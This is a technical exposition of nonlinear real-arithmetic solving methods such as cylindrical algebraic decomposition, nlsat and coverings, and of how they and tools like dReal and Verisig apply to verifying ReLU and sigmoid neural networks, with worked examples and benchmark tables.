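The problem is to find a point inside the unit circle and beyond one of the two branches of a hyperbola. The circle is the zero set of p = x² + y² − 1, and the hyperbola is the zero set of q = xy − ½.

CAD starts with projection, which eliminates y. It computes polynomials in x alone whose roots include every place where the arrangement of the curves above the x-axis changes. There are three kinds of change to look for:

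- Two y-values of the same curve can merge, which makes the discriminant zero. The discriminant of ay² + by + c is b² − 4ac, so for p it is 4(1 − x²). This is zero at x = −1 and x = 1, the left and right ends of the circle.
- A y-value can run off to infinity, which happens where the leading coefficient, the coefficient of the highest power of y, is zero. For q this coefficient is x. The hyperbola has y = 1/(2x), so it has no y-value at x = 0.
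- Two curves can meet, which makes their resultant zero. Here one can find the resultant by substituting y = 1/(2x) into p and multiplying by x², which gives (x² − ½)². It is zero at x = −1/√2 and x = 1/√2.

Nalbach and Kremer (2024) explain in *Extensions of the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering Method for Quantifiers* that each curve's y-values change continuously and stay distinct between the roots of these polynomials. Within each such interval, the y-values of two different curves either coincide throughout or never meet.

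The next phase isolates the roots on the line by finding, for each root, an interval with rational endpoints that contains no other root. The program can do this by repeatedly halving an interval and applying Descartes' rule of signs, which bounds the number of roots by the number of sign changes among the coefficients. For 1/√2, the interval from ½ to ¾ works. The five critical values −1, −1/√2, 0, 1/√2 and 1 divide the x-axis into 11 cells (five points and six open intervals).

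The last phase, lifting, returns to the plane. The program picks a sample x from each of the 11 cells, substitutes it into p and q, and finds their roots in y. If there are k distinct roots, they divide the vertical line above the sample into a stack of 2k + 1 cells. The number and order of the roots cannot change within a cell of the x-axis, so this stack represents the one above the whole cell.

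The table covers x ≥ 0. The cells for negative x are mirror images, since replacing (x, y) by (−x, −y) changes neither polynomial.

| Cell on the x-axis | Sample x | Roots in y | Cells in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | −1, 1 | 5 |
| 0 < x < 1/√2 | 0.5 | −0.87, 0.87, 1 | 7 |
| x = 1/√2 | 1/√2 | −0.71, 0.71 | 5 |
| 1/√2 < x < 1 | 0.9 | −0.44, 0.44, 0.56 | 7 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 5 |
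| x > 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 |

The plane therefore has 5 + 2 × (7 + 5 + 7 + 5 + 3) = 59 cells, and none of their samples satisfies both constraints, so the query is UNSAT. At x = 0.5, for example, the circle requires y to lie between −0.87 and 0.87, but the hyperbola requires y > 1. At x = 1/√2 the two curves touch, and y would have to be both below and above 0.71.

A person could prove this in one line. Since (x − y)² is never negative, x² + y² is at least 2xy, so xy > ½ would make x² + y² greater than 1. CAD takes much longer, but it doesn't require anyone to find the right inequality.

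If the query had ≤ and ≥ instead of < and >, it would be SAT, but only at the points where the curves touch, (1/√2, 1/√2) and its mirror image. Each of these points is a cell by itself, and a program that tested only rational points would miss both. Strict inequalities are easier because any solution has a small disc of other solutions around it, so a program can ignore cells that are only points or curves. *A Hybrid SMT-NRA Solver* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) handles strict inequalities with a variant called *OpenCAD*, which builds only the cells with positive area or volume. For the original query, that means building 20 of the 59 cells.

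### Doubly exponential growth

The unit circle alone gives a CAD with 13 cells, and adding the hyperbola raises the number to 59. Adding variables increases the number much more steeply, because each projection step works on the results of the previous one.

According to *More is Less* (Promies, Nalbach and colleagues, 2025), two polynomials of degree d in every variable can have a resultant of degree 2d² in each remaining variable. Starting from degree 2, three eliminations can produce degrees of 8, 128 and 32,768. For n variables, the degree and the running time can grow like d to the power 2ⁿ, which is called doubly exponential growth because the exponent itself grows exponentially. With d = 2, this is about 4 billion for five variables and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten, whereas case splits on ten ReLUs give at most 1,024 cases.

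Matching lower bounds show that a better program could not avoid this growth. James Davenport and Joos Heintz proved in 1988 that eliminating the quantifiers from some formulas produces an answer of doubly exponential length. For CAD, *Using Machine Learning to Improve Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (Huang, England and colleagues, 2018) cites a result by Christopher Brown and Davenport that the growth is inherent in the decomposition, however one computes it. Brown and Davenport also found problems for which one variable order leads to doubly exponential output and another to output of constant size.

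The variable order matters in small problems too. Huang and colleagues' program produced 27 cells for the polynomial ax² + bx + c with one order of its four variables, and 115 with the coefficients in the reverse order. Every variable in a verification query is existentially quantified, so the solver can use any order. A common rule of thumb is to eliminate variables of low degree first.

The choice of projection polynomials also affects how much computation is needed. According to Nalbach and Kremer, Collins's original choice always works but includes more polynomials than later versions need. McCallum's smaller set can fail if a polynomial vanishes along a whole line, as xz − y does for every z when x = y = 0. Daniel Lazard's set is about as small and handles these cases, although it was fully proved correct only later. England's *Recent Developments in Real Quantifier Elimination and Cylindrical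 Algebraic Decomposition* (2024) describes such improvements as pushing back a "doubly exponential wall" without removing it.

The lower bound for quantifier elimination relies on formulas that alternate between "for all" and "there exists", but verification queries have no such alternation. Singly exponential algorithms for purely existential problems have existed since the 1980s. For m polynomials of degree at most d in n variables, they take at most about (md)^(cn) steps, for some constant c. But Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues (2020) report in *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* that no implementation had achieved this bound in general.

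The constant c is one reason to be careful with such bounds. For two quadratic polynomials in two variables, (md)^(cn) is 16 if c is 1, but about 10¹² if c is 10. An algorithm with a better bound can still be slower on every problem small enough to solve. CAD has a worse bound, but it has had decades of improvements and remains the usual basis for complete solvers.

### nlsat: guess first, then generalise

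An SMT solver needs only one solution or a proof that none exists, rather than a decomposition of the whole space. Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura's algorithm nlsat, published in 2012, therefore starts by guessing values and computes projections only when a guess fails. Ding and colleagues note that Z3 and Yices2 both implement this model-constructing search.

Unlike DPLL(T), nlsat has no separate theory solver. A single search assigns truth values to the constraints and real values to the variables, one variable at a time. Suppose it has made both constraints of the worked example true and then sets x = 0.5. The circle now requires y < 0.87 and the hyperbola requires y > 1, so no value of y satisfies both.

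nlsat now uses projection to find how far the same conflict extends. The discriminant, leading coefficient and resultant from before have no roots between 0 and 1/√2, so the conflict occurs for every x in that interval. The solver learns the clause

not (x² + y² < 1) or not (xy > ½) or x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1/√2

and has to choose its next x elsewhere. The last two conditions do not occur in the original query. In this respect nlsat differs from the clause learning used for ReLU networks, where the clauses only combine phases that the query already contains.

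The projection can also be smaller than in a full CAD. At x = 2, the circle constraint alone rules out every y, so the solver can exclude all x > 1 using only the discriminant of p, without considering the hyperbola.

With more variables, computing the excluded cell can still take most of the running time. Promies and colleagues save time by making some cells smaller. If a complicated polynomial bounds y near the sample, they insert a constant bound between it and the sample, such as y < 0.8 instead of y < √(1 − x²) at x = 0.5. The resultant of another polynomial with y − 0.8 is easy to compute by substituting 0.8 for y. However, the search may need more cells to cover the space, and Promies and colleagues found that inserting bounds helps only with suitable rules for when to do so. Without further safeguards, inserting bounds could also prevent the search from ever ending.

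For satisfiable queries, a solver can look for a solution without any systematic search. Ding and colleagues' solver HELMS starts at some point and jumps to a neighbouring cell if this brings the constraints closer to being satisfied. Earlier methods jumped only along lines, which can miss a solution. Take the constraints

x² + y² − z² < 0 and (x − 3)² + y² + (z + ½)² < 7

and the starting point (0, 0, 2). No change to x alone satisfies both constraints, but changing x and z together can reach the solution (1.5, 0, 1.6). HELMS therefore also searches planes, using the model-constructing search on two variables at a time. If the jumps find nothing, it continues with complete methods.

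### Cylindrical algebraic coverings

nlsat requires a solver in which Boolean search and real arithmetic are intertwined. Ábrahám and colleagues designed a method that keeps them apart and so fits the DPLL(T) architecture. It takes a conjunction of constraints and covers the space with cells on which at least one constraint fails. The cells of a covering may overlap, which allows them to be larger and fewer than those of a decomposition. The solver cvc5 uses this method.

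Babatunde, England and Sadeghimanesh (2026), in *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT*, illustrate it with three constraints that have no common solution:

y > x + 1, y > 1 − x, y < 0

The method first tries x = 0. The first constraint becomes y > 1, which conflicts with y < 0. This conflict holds whenever x + 1 is positive, so the method excludes all x > −1. It then tries x = −3, where the second constraint becomes y > 4. This also conflicts with y < 0, as it does for all x < 1. The two intervals cover the whole x-axis, so the constraints are UNSAT. Each interval has two cells above it, one for each constraint in the conflict, which makes four cells in total, compared with 43 in a full CAD of the three lines.

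In three dimensions the saving can be larger because the method may not need every projection. Ábrahám and colleagues give an example with three polynomials whose full CAD has 3,509 cells and took about 20 seconds to compute in Maple. The covering method excluded values of x around 0 and then around 2. The third value it tried, x = 5, led to the solution (5, 1, 0).

They also explain how the covering method differs from nlsat. When a guess for x and y leaves no value for z, nlsat immediately describes the excluded cell in terms of both x and y, which takes two rounds of projection. The covering method first tries other values of y with the same x, and carries out the second round only if every y fails. Since repeated projection causes the doubly exponential growth, avoiding a round can save a lot of time. However, nlsat keeps its learned clauses for the rest of the search, while the covering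 method keeps an excluded cell only along the current path.

Like simplex, the covering method should report as few conflicting constraints as possible to the Boolean search. Finding the shortest list is a problem in itself, because several groups of constraints may exclude the same interval. On instances taken from standard SMT problems, Babatunde and colleagues solved 95.5% with two simple reduction rules. They solved each of the rest in less than a millisecond with a method based on linear programming. They had not yet built these techniques into a solver, so the effect on total running time is unknown.

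### Benchmark results

Ábrahám and colleagues compared four methods in the same solver, SMT-RAT, so that implementation differences would matter less. The test set contained 11,489 problems in quantifier-free nonlinear real arithmetic (QF_NRA), and each had a time limit of 60 seconds.

| Method | SAT solved | UNSAT solved | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CAD | 4,277 | 3,407 | 66.9% |
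| CAD built up step by step | 4,309 | 4,207 | 74.1% |
| Coverings | 4,365 | 4,373 | 76.1% |
| nlsat | 4,521 | 4,409 | 77.7% |

Coverings solved 966 more UNSAT problems than plain CAD, but only 88 more SAT problems. This fits the design, since a covering saves the most work when the whole space has to be excluded. The program was an early version that could not reuse work between calls. In 82 problems, a polynomial vanished along a whole line, so the theory no longer guaranteed that an UNSAT answer was correct, although all the answers given were correct.

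*QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024), from the annual SMT solver competition SMT-COMP, lists more recent results on 3,104 problems, with a limit of 20 minutes each. Z3-alpha is a variant of Z3.

| Solver | Solved | SAT | UNSAT | Solved within 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3-alpha | 2,813 | 1,418 | 1,395 | 2,430 |
| cvc5 | 2,788 | 1,360 | 1,428 | 2,516 |
| Yices2 | 2,693 | 1,362 | 1,331 | 2,584 |
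| SMT-RAT | 2,579 | 1,289 | 1,290 | 2,272 |

cvc5 proved the most problems UNSAT, while Yices2 solved the most within 24 seconds. It would be wrong to read this as a contest between coverings and nlsat, because many solvers try fast incomplete methods before they turn to a complete one, as Babatunde and colleagues point out. In 2025, SMT-RAT came first in a separate track where solvers had to supply a solution that the organisers could check. It solved 2,090 of 2,777 problems and cvc5 solved 2,017, according to SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_NRA logic in the Model Validation Track* (2025).

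These solvers can solve many polynomial problems that arise in practice. But the number of problems solved is weak evidence of how many variables they can handle, and a network has at least one variable per neuron.

### Why CAD is a poor fit for ReLU networks

The constraints f(f − b) = 0, f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b encode a ReLU with input b and output f as polynomial constraints, so CAD can in principle decide any ReLU query. Each b can be replaced by its affine expression, but every ReLU still adds a variable f. An ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs and 5 inputs, therefore needs 305 variables. CAD's worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, and 2 to the power 2³⁰⁵ has about 2 × 10⁹¹ digits, whereas the number of phase combinations, 2³⁰⁰, has 91 digits.

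That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the polynomials in a ReLU query are products of linear factors and their degrees need not explode. The number of cells still grows quickly, as the small network demonstrates. After substituting b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂, query B has three variables, and its polynomials are built from eight linear expressions:

- x − 1 and x + 1, for the input bounds
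- f₁ and f₁ − x, for the left ReLU
- f₂ and f₂ + x, for the right ReLU
- f₁ + f₂ − x − ½ and f₁ + f₂ + x − ½, for the output constraints

Eliminating f₂ and then f₁ gives seven critical values of x: −1, −½, −¼, 0, ¼, ½ and 1. A full CAD has 15 cells on the x-axis, 175 in the plane of x and f₁, and 1,441 in the whole space. A single case split reduces the same query to two LPs.

Most of these cells are irrelevant to the network. CAD divides the space wherever a polynomial changes sign, even in regions that other constraints already rule out. For instance, it divides the space at x = −½, where the output y = 0 of two inactive ReLUs would meet the line y = x + ½, even though both ReLUs are inactive only at x = 0.

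A solver can avoid much of this waste by using the equations. Ábrahám and colleagues note that each equation in the input reduces the exponent in CAD's doubly exponential bound, and a ReLU query has one equation for every neuron. The covering method also benefits from the equations. If it samples x = ½ on query B, the constraints force f₁ = ½ and f₂ = 0, just as running the network on that input would. The output is ½, but the query requires at least 1. Projection then shows that the same conflict holds for all x > 0. A second sample, x = −½, excludes all x < 0, and a third excludes x = 0, so the covering consists of the network's two activation regions and the point between them.

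With one input, a covering does almost as well as case splits. The difficulty returns with more inputs because the cells have to be cylindrical, which means arranging them in stacks. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, the method must project the boundaries of the regions from five dimensions to four, then to three, and so on. The network's first layer has 50 ReLUs, whose phases change along 50 hyperplanes. Taking all the resultants gives up to 1,225 hyperplanes in the first projection, 749,700 in the second and about 281 billion in the third, although the original 50 hyperplanes create at most 2,369,936 regions. Coverings and nlsat avoid some of this work by computing only the projections needed near each sample, but they still eliminate the inputs one by one.

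Simplex doesn't project, and one Farkas certificate can refute an entire region. In Babatunde and colleagues' example, adding y > x + 1 and y > 1 − x gives 2y > 2, which contradicts y < 0, so the refutation needs no cells or sample values for x.

OpenCAD and HELMS, two of the faster polynomial methods, cannot handle the ReLU encoding because they accept only strict inequalities and the encoding includes the equation f(f − b) = 0. A ReLU query with rational weights and linear constraints also does not need CAD's ability to compute with numbers like 1/√2.

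### Fourier–Motzkin elimination and virtual substitution

Fourier–Motzkin elimination also removes one variable at a time, but only from linear inequalities. It pairs every lower bound on the variable with every upper bound. In Babatunde and colleagues' example, the lower bounds on y are x + 1 and 1 − x, and the upper bound is 0. The pairs give x + 1 < 0 and 1 − x < 0, so x would have to be both below −1 and above 1.

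The method is simple and complete for conjunctions of linear constraints, but the number of inequalities can grow very quickly. If half of 100 inequalities are lower bounds on a variable and half are upper bounds, eliminating that variable gives 2,500. With the same even split, the next two steps give about 1.6 million and 610 billion. Solvers can remove redundant inequalities as they go, but simplex avoids this growth by keeping the original constraints and only rewriting its equations.

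Virtual substitution handles polynomials of low degree. Instead of dividing the line into cells, it replaces a variable with a short list of test points written as formulas, such as the two roots of a quadratic or a point just above one of them. In the worked example, eliminating y this way leads to the condition

4x⁴ − 4x² + 1 < 0

The left-hand side is (2x² − 1)², which is never negative, so the query is UNSAT. But the degree has risen from 2 to 4, and after a few more eliminations there may be no usable formula for the roots. Promies and colleagues therefore list both methods among the fast but incomplete ways for nlsat to explain a conflict. A solver can try them first and fall back on CAD.

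Virtual substitution needs no square roots on the ReLU encoding, because the solutions of f(f − b) = 0 are f = 0 and f = b. Substituting these into f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b leaves b ≤ 0 in the first case and b ≥ 0 in the second. These are the two phases of the ReLU, so the method turns the polynomial encoding back into a case split. It can produce 2ᵏ cases for k ReLUs, and it has no bound propagation or triangle relaxation to rule them out early.

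## Polynomial properties and smooth activations in practice

Cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) works well with two or three variables but badly with hundreds, so tools for nonlinear verification are designed to use it only on small problems.

In a ReLU network, the nonlinear arithmetic usually comes from the property. Take adaptive cruise control, where a network sets a car's acceleration. Suppose the gap to the car ahead is p and shrinks at speed v. If the car brakes at rate B, the gap stops shrinking after v/B seconds, by which time it has lost v²/(2B). Now suppose the network accelerates at rate a instead, and its next decision comes T seconds later. Full braking can then still prevent a crash only if

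p > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2B)

T and B are known constants, v is an input of the network, and a is its output. The formula contains v², va and a², so linear constraints cannot express it exactly.

### From a proof about physics to a query about a network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method called VerSAILLE for such properties. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each situation. For cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking, but it permits other accelerations only when the gap and speed meet certain conditions. An engineer then proves that a controller that stays within the envelope never causes a crash, however long it runs. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine a program's decisions with differential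 equations for motion. For some systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance, the control literature already contains a suitable proof.

The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves. VerSAILLE turns the envelope and the invariant into a query for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network chooses a forbidden action. If the query is UNSAT, the network always chooses actions the envelope permits, so the envelope's guarantee also applies to the network.

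The guarantee covers unlimited time, although the query concerns only a single run of the network. This does not contradict the undecidability of reachability for networks in a loop, because the method requires an envelope and an invariant in advance. A SAT answer shows that the network leaves the envelope, but it does not prove that a crash will follow, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary.

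### Linear queries first, polynomials last

Verifiers such as nnenum and Marabou accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which uses a linear verifier for most of the work and calls a nonlinear solver only at the end. The small network can illustrate it. Suppose the property is that y is always less than x² + 0.3, so the query is

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), y ≥ x² + 0.3

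Mosaic first replaces the curve with straight lines. The tangents to x² at −1, 0 and 1 all lie on or below the curve, so every solution must also satisfy

y ≥ 0.3, y ≥ 2x − 0.7, y ≥ −2x − 0.7

A linear verifier can handle these constraints. It finds the candidate x = 0.5, y = 0.5, which is spurious because 0.5² + 0.3 = 0.55.

Instead of rejecting just this point, Mosaic considers all the inputs with the same activation pattern. On that region the network is affine, in this case y = x, and the candidates are the inputs from 0.3 to 0.7. The remaining problem has one variable:

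0.3 ≤ x ≤ 0.7 and x ≥ x² + 0.3

The solver Z3 can decide this exactly. Since x² − x + 0.3 equals (x − ½)² + 0.05, it is always positive and there is no solution. There is no solution for negative x either, so the query is UNSAT.

Better lines can make the last step unnecessary. The tangent at ½ gives x² ≥ x − ¼, so the query would require y ≥ x + 0.05, which contradicts y = x. Approximation alone can fail when the margin disappears. If the query required y > x² + ¼, it would still be UNSAT, but only the tangents at exactly ½ and −½ could prove it. Any other choice would leave spurious candidates for Z3 to remove.

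These final problems have at most as many variables as the network has inputs, regardless of its number of neurons. For M basic constraints, N ReLUs and I inputs, Teuber and colleagues put the worst case at about 2^(M + N + 2^I) steps, compared with 2^(M + 2^(N + I)) for CAD on the whole network. With 270 ReLUs and three inputs, the first exponent is M + 278 and the second is M plus about 1.5 × 10⁸².

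Mosaic must also handle complicated combinations of "and" and "or". An ordinary DPLL(T) search would call the verifier once for each combination of constraints, and many combinations share the same input region, so the verifier would analyse that region repeatedly. Mosaic divides the input space first and collects all the forbidden outputs for each piece into one query. For the aircraft networks described next, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, whereas simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

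### Results for collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic in a tool called N³V, which combines nnenum with Z3. They tested it mainly on a set of networks for vertical collision avoidance. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs and advises a pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid one of the two. They verified the networks for intruders in level flight, over the full range of heights, speeds and times to a possible collision. They left out the advisory "clear of conflict", as an earlier proof for this system had done.

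| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at 1500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
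| Strengthen climb to 1500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

For the unsafe networks, most of the verification time went into listing every region that contains a counterexample, which is useful for retraining or for designing a backup controller. In one counterexample, the network changed the advisory from climb to descend, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

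The proof for "do not climb" depended on Z3, because the linear approximation left spurious counterexamples. Both safe results apply only to level flight. In a non-exhaustive search of other flight paths, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

With 270 ReLUs, these were the largest networks they had verified. According to Teuber and colleagues, earlier work on safety over unlimited time had not gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings. Verifying the cruise-control networks took less time, 47 to 300 seconds each, depending on their size and the linear approximation.

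### Quantifier elimination on networks

An SMT solver returns yes or no, but quantifier elimination can return a formula. Eliminating x, f₁ and f₂ from the constraints of the small network gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, the exact range of the output, whereas interval propagation gave 0 to 2. One can also leave a parameter free. For "there exists an input with y ≥ t", the result is t ≤ 1, which answers the question for every threshold t.

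Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan applied this idea to the ACAS Xu networks in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They used the program Redlog, which combines virtual substitution with a version of CAD. Redlog could not process a network with 300 ReLUs as a single formula, so they computed the exact range of one neuron at a time, layer by layer. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so several processors can work on them in parallel.

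The method works best for local robustness, where the input region is small. Most ReLUs then stay in one phase, so most of the network is affine, and the method depends on this to keep each elimination problem small. The constraints are linear, so the ability to handle polynomials doesn't help here, and star sets with LPs can compute the same exact ranges.

### Repairing a network

Polynomials are unavoidable when the weights are unknown. In *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, Cohen and Stricman (2022) take a trained network that violates a property and look for new values for a few of its weights that make the property hold while otherwise changing the network as little as possible.

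Suppose the small network should output at most 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1, and the repair may change the weight w of the left ReLU. The output for these inputs is w·f₁, a product of two unknowns. The question is also now whether there exists a w such that the property holds for every x, which combines an existential and a universal quantifier. Any w up to 0.5 works for this network, and the smallest change lowers the weight from 1 to 0.5.

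Cohen and Stricman gave such formulas to Z3 and could repair ReLU networks with up to a few hundred parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. They also tried quantifier elimination to remove the "for every" quantifier before calling Z3, but the available programs were too slow even for these small networks.

They describe the repair problem as complete for Σ₂, a class one level above NP for problems of the form "there exists ... such that for all ...". This probably understates the difficulty, because if all the weights may change, repair includes fitting a finite set of data exactly as a special case. That problem is ∃ℝ-complete, and nobody knows whether ∃ℝ lies within Σ₂.

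### What users can write in VNN-LIB 2.0

Verifiers need a common language for queries, and most use VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file contains the constraints, and the network is in a separate file, usually in ONNX format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) replaces the first version, which had no precise grammar and allowed only one network with one input and one output.

The polynomial query from the Mosaic example needs a single line in the new version, apart from the declarations and the bounds on x:

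`(assert (>= Y[0] (+ (* X[0] X[0]) 0.3)))`

Its grammar allows addition, subtraction and multiplication, including products of two variables, so users can write any polynomial constraint. It does not include division, exponentials or sines. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the improvements over version 1.0, whereas Roy and colleagues state that the arithmetic operations are the same in both versions. The practical difference may be that version 1.0 left tool developers to decide which syntax to accept.

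Users can now also:

- constrain neurons inside the network, not just its inputs and outputs;
- refer to several networks in one query, and declare that two of them are the same or differ only in their weights;
- state which type of number the solver should assume for each network.

Declaring two copies of one network lets users state that a larger input never gives a smaller output, or that the network is robust around every input. Users previously had to merge the copies into one large network, and the solver could not detect that bounds for one copy might also apply to the other.

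The number types address the difference between real arithmetic and the arithmetic of the deployed network. A query with the type float32 concerns the network as it runs with 32-bit numbers. If the type is "real", the user explicitly permits the solver to treat the network as a function over the real numbers and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed network.

The 2026 competition included a nonlinear adaptive cruise-control benchmark that exists only in the new format. It has one network and 50 queries, and the time limits total 1.4 hours, or about 100 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues do not describe its constraints. α,β-CROWN received the full 600 points on the six benchmarks in the track that includes this one, so no tool did better on it. Points are awarded relative to the best tool, so they do not show how many of the 50 queries α,β-CROWN solved.

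### Deciding a query to within δ

Sigmoid and tanh networks use the exponential function, for which no complete procedure is known. The solver dReal avoids this problem by allowing a small tolerance δ. It returns either UNSAT, meaning the query has no solution, or "satisfiable within δ", meaning there is a solution if every constraint may be off by up to δ.

dReal keeps a box, with one interval for each variable, and alternates between pruning and splitting. Take a neuron that computes σ(2x) for x between 0 and 1, and the query

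σ(2x) ≥ x + 0.55

Pruning uses one side of the constraint to narrow the other. Since x is at least 0, σ(2x) must be at least 0.55, which requires x ≥ 0.100. Since x is at most 1, σ(2x) is at most 0.881, so x is at most 0.331. Repeating this with the tighter bounds gives x ≥ 0.310 and x ≤ 0.110. No number satisfies both, so the query is UNSAT.

Sometimes pruning makes no progress. On the query y ≥ x² + 0.3 for the small network, interval arithmetic bounds the two ReLUs separately and allows y to reach 2. This permits x² up to 1.7, so the bounds on x do not change. The solver then splits the box at x = 0. In the right half, y = x, and five rounds of pruning empty it. The left half works the same way.

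If the variables are bounded and the functions are continuous, a finite number of halvings makes a box so small that the estimated value of each constraint varies by less than δ across it. Then either some constraint fails everywhere in the box according to the estimate, and the solver discards the box, or every point in the box satisfies every constraint to within δ. The search therefore always ends. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proved a general theorem of this kind in 2012.

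With this tolerance, dReal never has to distinguish a function that just touches a limit from one that misses it by 10⁻¹⁰⁰. For example, σ(2x) ≥ x + 0.5001 has no solution for x between 0 and 1, but x = 0 misses the bound by 0.0001. With δ = 0.001, dReal may return either answer. As in the tolerant version of reachability, UNSAT is still a proof, but the other answer may be a false alarm. If running the network on the suggested input does not confirm a counterexample, the user can try again with a smaller δ.

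The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables the solver has to split. Cutting each interval into 100 pieces gives 10,000 boxes for two variables and 10 billion for five.

### dReal on a perception network

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, kept the number of inputs small even for images. They studied a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They trained a second network, the decoder, to draw the camera image for any given distance and angle, instead of allowing arbitrary changes to pixels. The query connects the two networks, so its only inputs are the distance and angle.

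The images have 16 × 16 pixels. The decoder has two layers of 64 ReLUs each and a sigmoid for each pixel, and the network under test has 64 tanh neurons. Together they contain 448 nonlinear neurons. Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and used dReal to try to prove, for each cell, that the estimate is always within 0.25 metres of the true distance.

| Result | Cells |
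|---|---|
| Property proved | 218 |
| Counterexample found | 56 |
| Undecided | 126 |

This took 208 hours on a 24-core machine, with up to five cells running at once. Counterexamples came faster than proofs. They were mostly near the marker when the angle was negative and about three metres away when it was positive, so the developers could tell when the network fails.

In a second experiment, the decoder had a third input that controlled a break in the painted line, and the permitted error was 0.5 metres. dReal proved the property for 89 of 242 cells, found counterexamples in 88 and left 65 undecided.

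These proofs apply only to images that the decoder can generate. Its images scored 0.823 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, so a real camera image may well differ from every image the proofs cover.

### A sigmoid as a differential equation

For sigmoid networks that control a physical system, Ivanov and colleagues' tool Verisig instead replaces each sigmoid with a differential equation, so that differential equations describe both the network and the physical system.

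For a neuron with input b, let f(t) = σ(tb). This starts at f(0) = ½ and reaches σ(b) at t = 1. Differentiating gives

df/dt = b·f·(1 − f)

which contains no exponential. With b = 2, for example, f starts at 0.5 and rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. It slows down as it approaches 1 and reaches σ(2), about 0.88, at t = 1.

Verisig runs all the neurons in a layer together from t = 0 to t = 1. It then uses their final values to calculate the inputs b of the next layer, resets every f to ½ and starts again. The result is a hybrid system, which switches between a finite number of modes and follows differential equations within each one. A network with L layers of N neurons needs L + 1 modes and 2N variables. A model of the car or aircraft is usually a hybrid system already, so the two systems can be joined and passed to an existing tool.

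The transformation is exact, but Flow*, the tool Ivanov and colleagues used for their timings, computes a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly others. Flow* can therefore prove safety for the period analysed but not a violation.

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig to prove that one network drives an underpowered car up a hill within given limits and that another steers a quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles. They also compared Verisig with a MILP solver given a piecewise linear approximation of each sigmoid. At a similar level of precision, the MILP solver was faster on small networks and on those with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly.

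One can also avoid nonlinear physics by training a ReLU network to imitate it. The designers of one competition benchmark did this for a quadrotor, so ReLUs are the only nonlinearities in the query. Ivanov and colleagues warn that it is then unclear how a property of the imitation relates to the actual system.

### Linear bounds and branching

Most competition tools treat smooth functions much like ReLUs. They enclose each curve between two straight lines and split the problem if the resulting bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN uses this method for sigmoid, tanh, sine and other functions, and its GenBaB component extends branching from ReLUs to general nonlinear functions.

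A sigmoid has no phases to split on, so the verifier splits the neuron's input interval instead. If the input b lies between −4 and 4, the upper bounding line can start at the left end of the curve and be tangent to it on the right, and the lower line can start at the right end and be tangent on the left. The vertical distance between the lines is about 0.20. Splitting the interval at 0 reduces the distance to 0.14 in each half. Splitting the right half again at 2 reduces it to 0.04 between 0 and 2 and 0.02 between 2 and 4.

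A ReLU on the same interval starts with a much larger error, since its triangle is 2 units high at b = 0, but a single split removes it. Once the intervals are short, halving one makes a sigmoid's error about four times smaller, but no finite number of splits reduces it to zero because a sigmoid never becomes straight. Case splits on ReLUs are therefore guaranteed to end in an exact answer, while branching on sigmoids may continue forever if the property holds without a margin. In practice the tool stops at its time limit and returns "unknown". Unlike dReal, it does not guarantee in that case that the constraints have a solution within a chosen δ.

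Networks with polynomial activations fall into the same group. Teuber and colleagues note that exact verification is decidable for them, but Mosaic does not apply because a squaring neuron is not affine on any region. A verifier can bound a square between a tangent and a chord, and split its interval as it would for a sigmoid.

The competition benchmark ml4acopf, which is about power grids, contains squares, sigmoids, sines and cosines. A ReLU network predicts how to run the grid's generators, and extra layers calculate how far the prediction violates physical and safety limits. The designers put the formulas for these violations into the network because VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions. The networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters and up to 402 inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 queries (62 proofs and 6 counterexamples), while PyRAT settled 40 and NNV 19. On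 another benchmark, with ReLU and sigmoid networks of up to 855,000 parameters, six tools settled all 72 queries.

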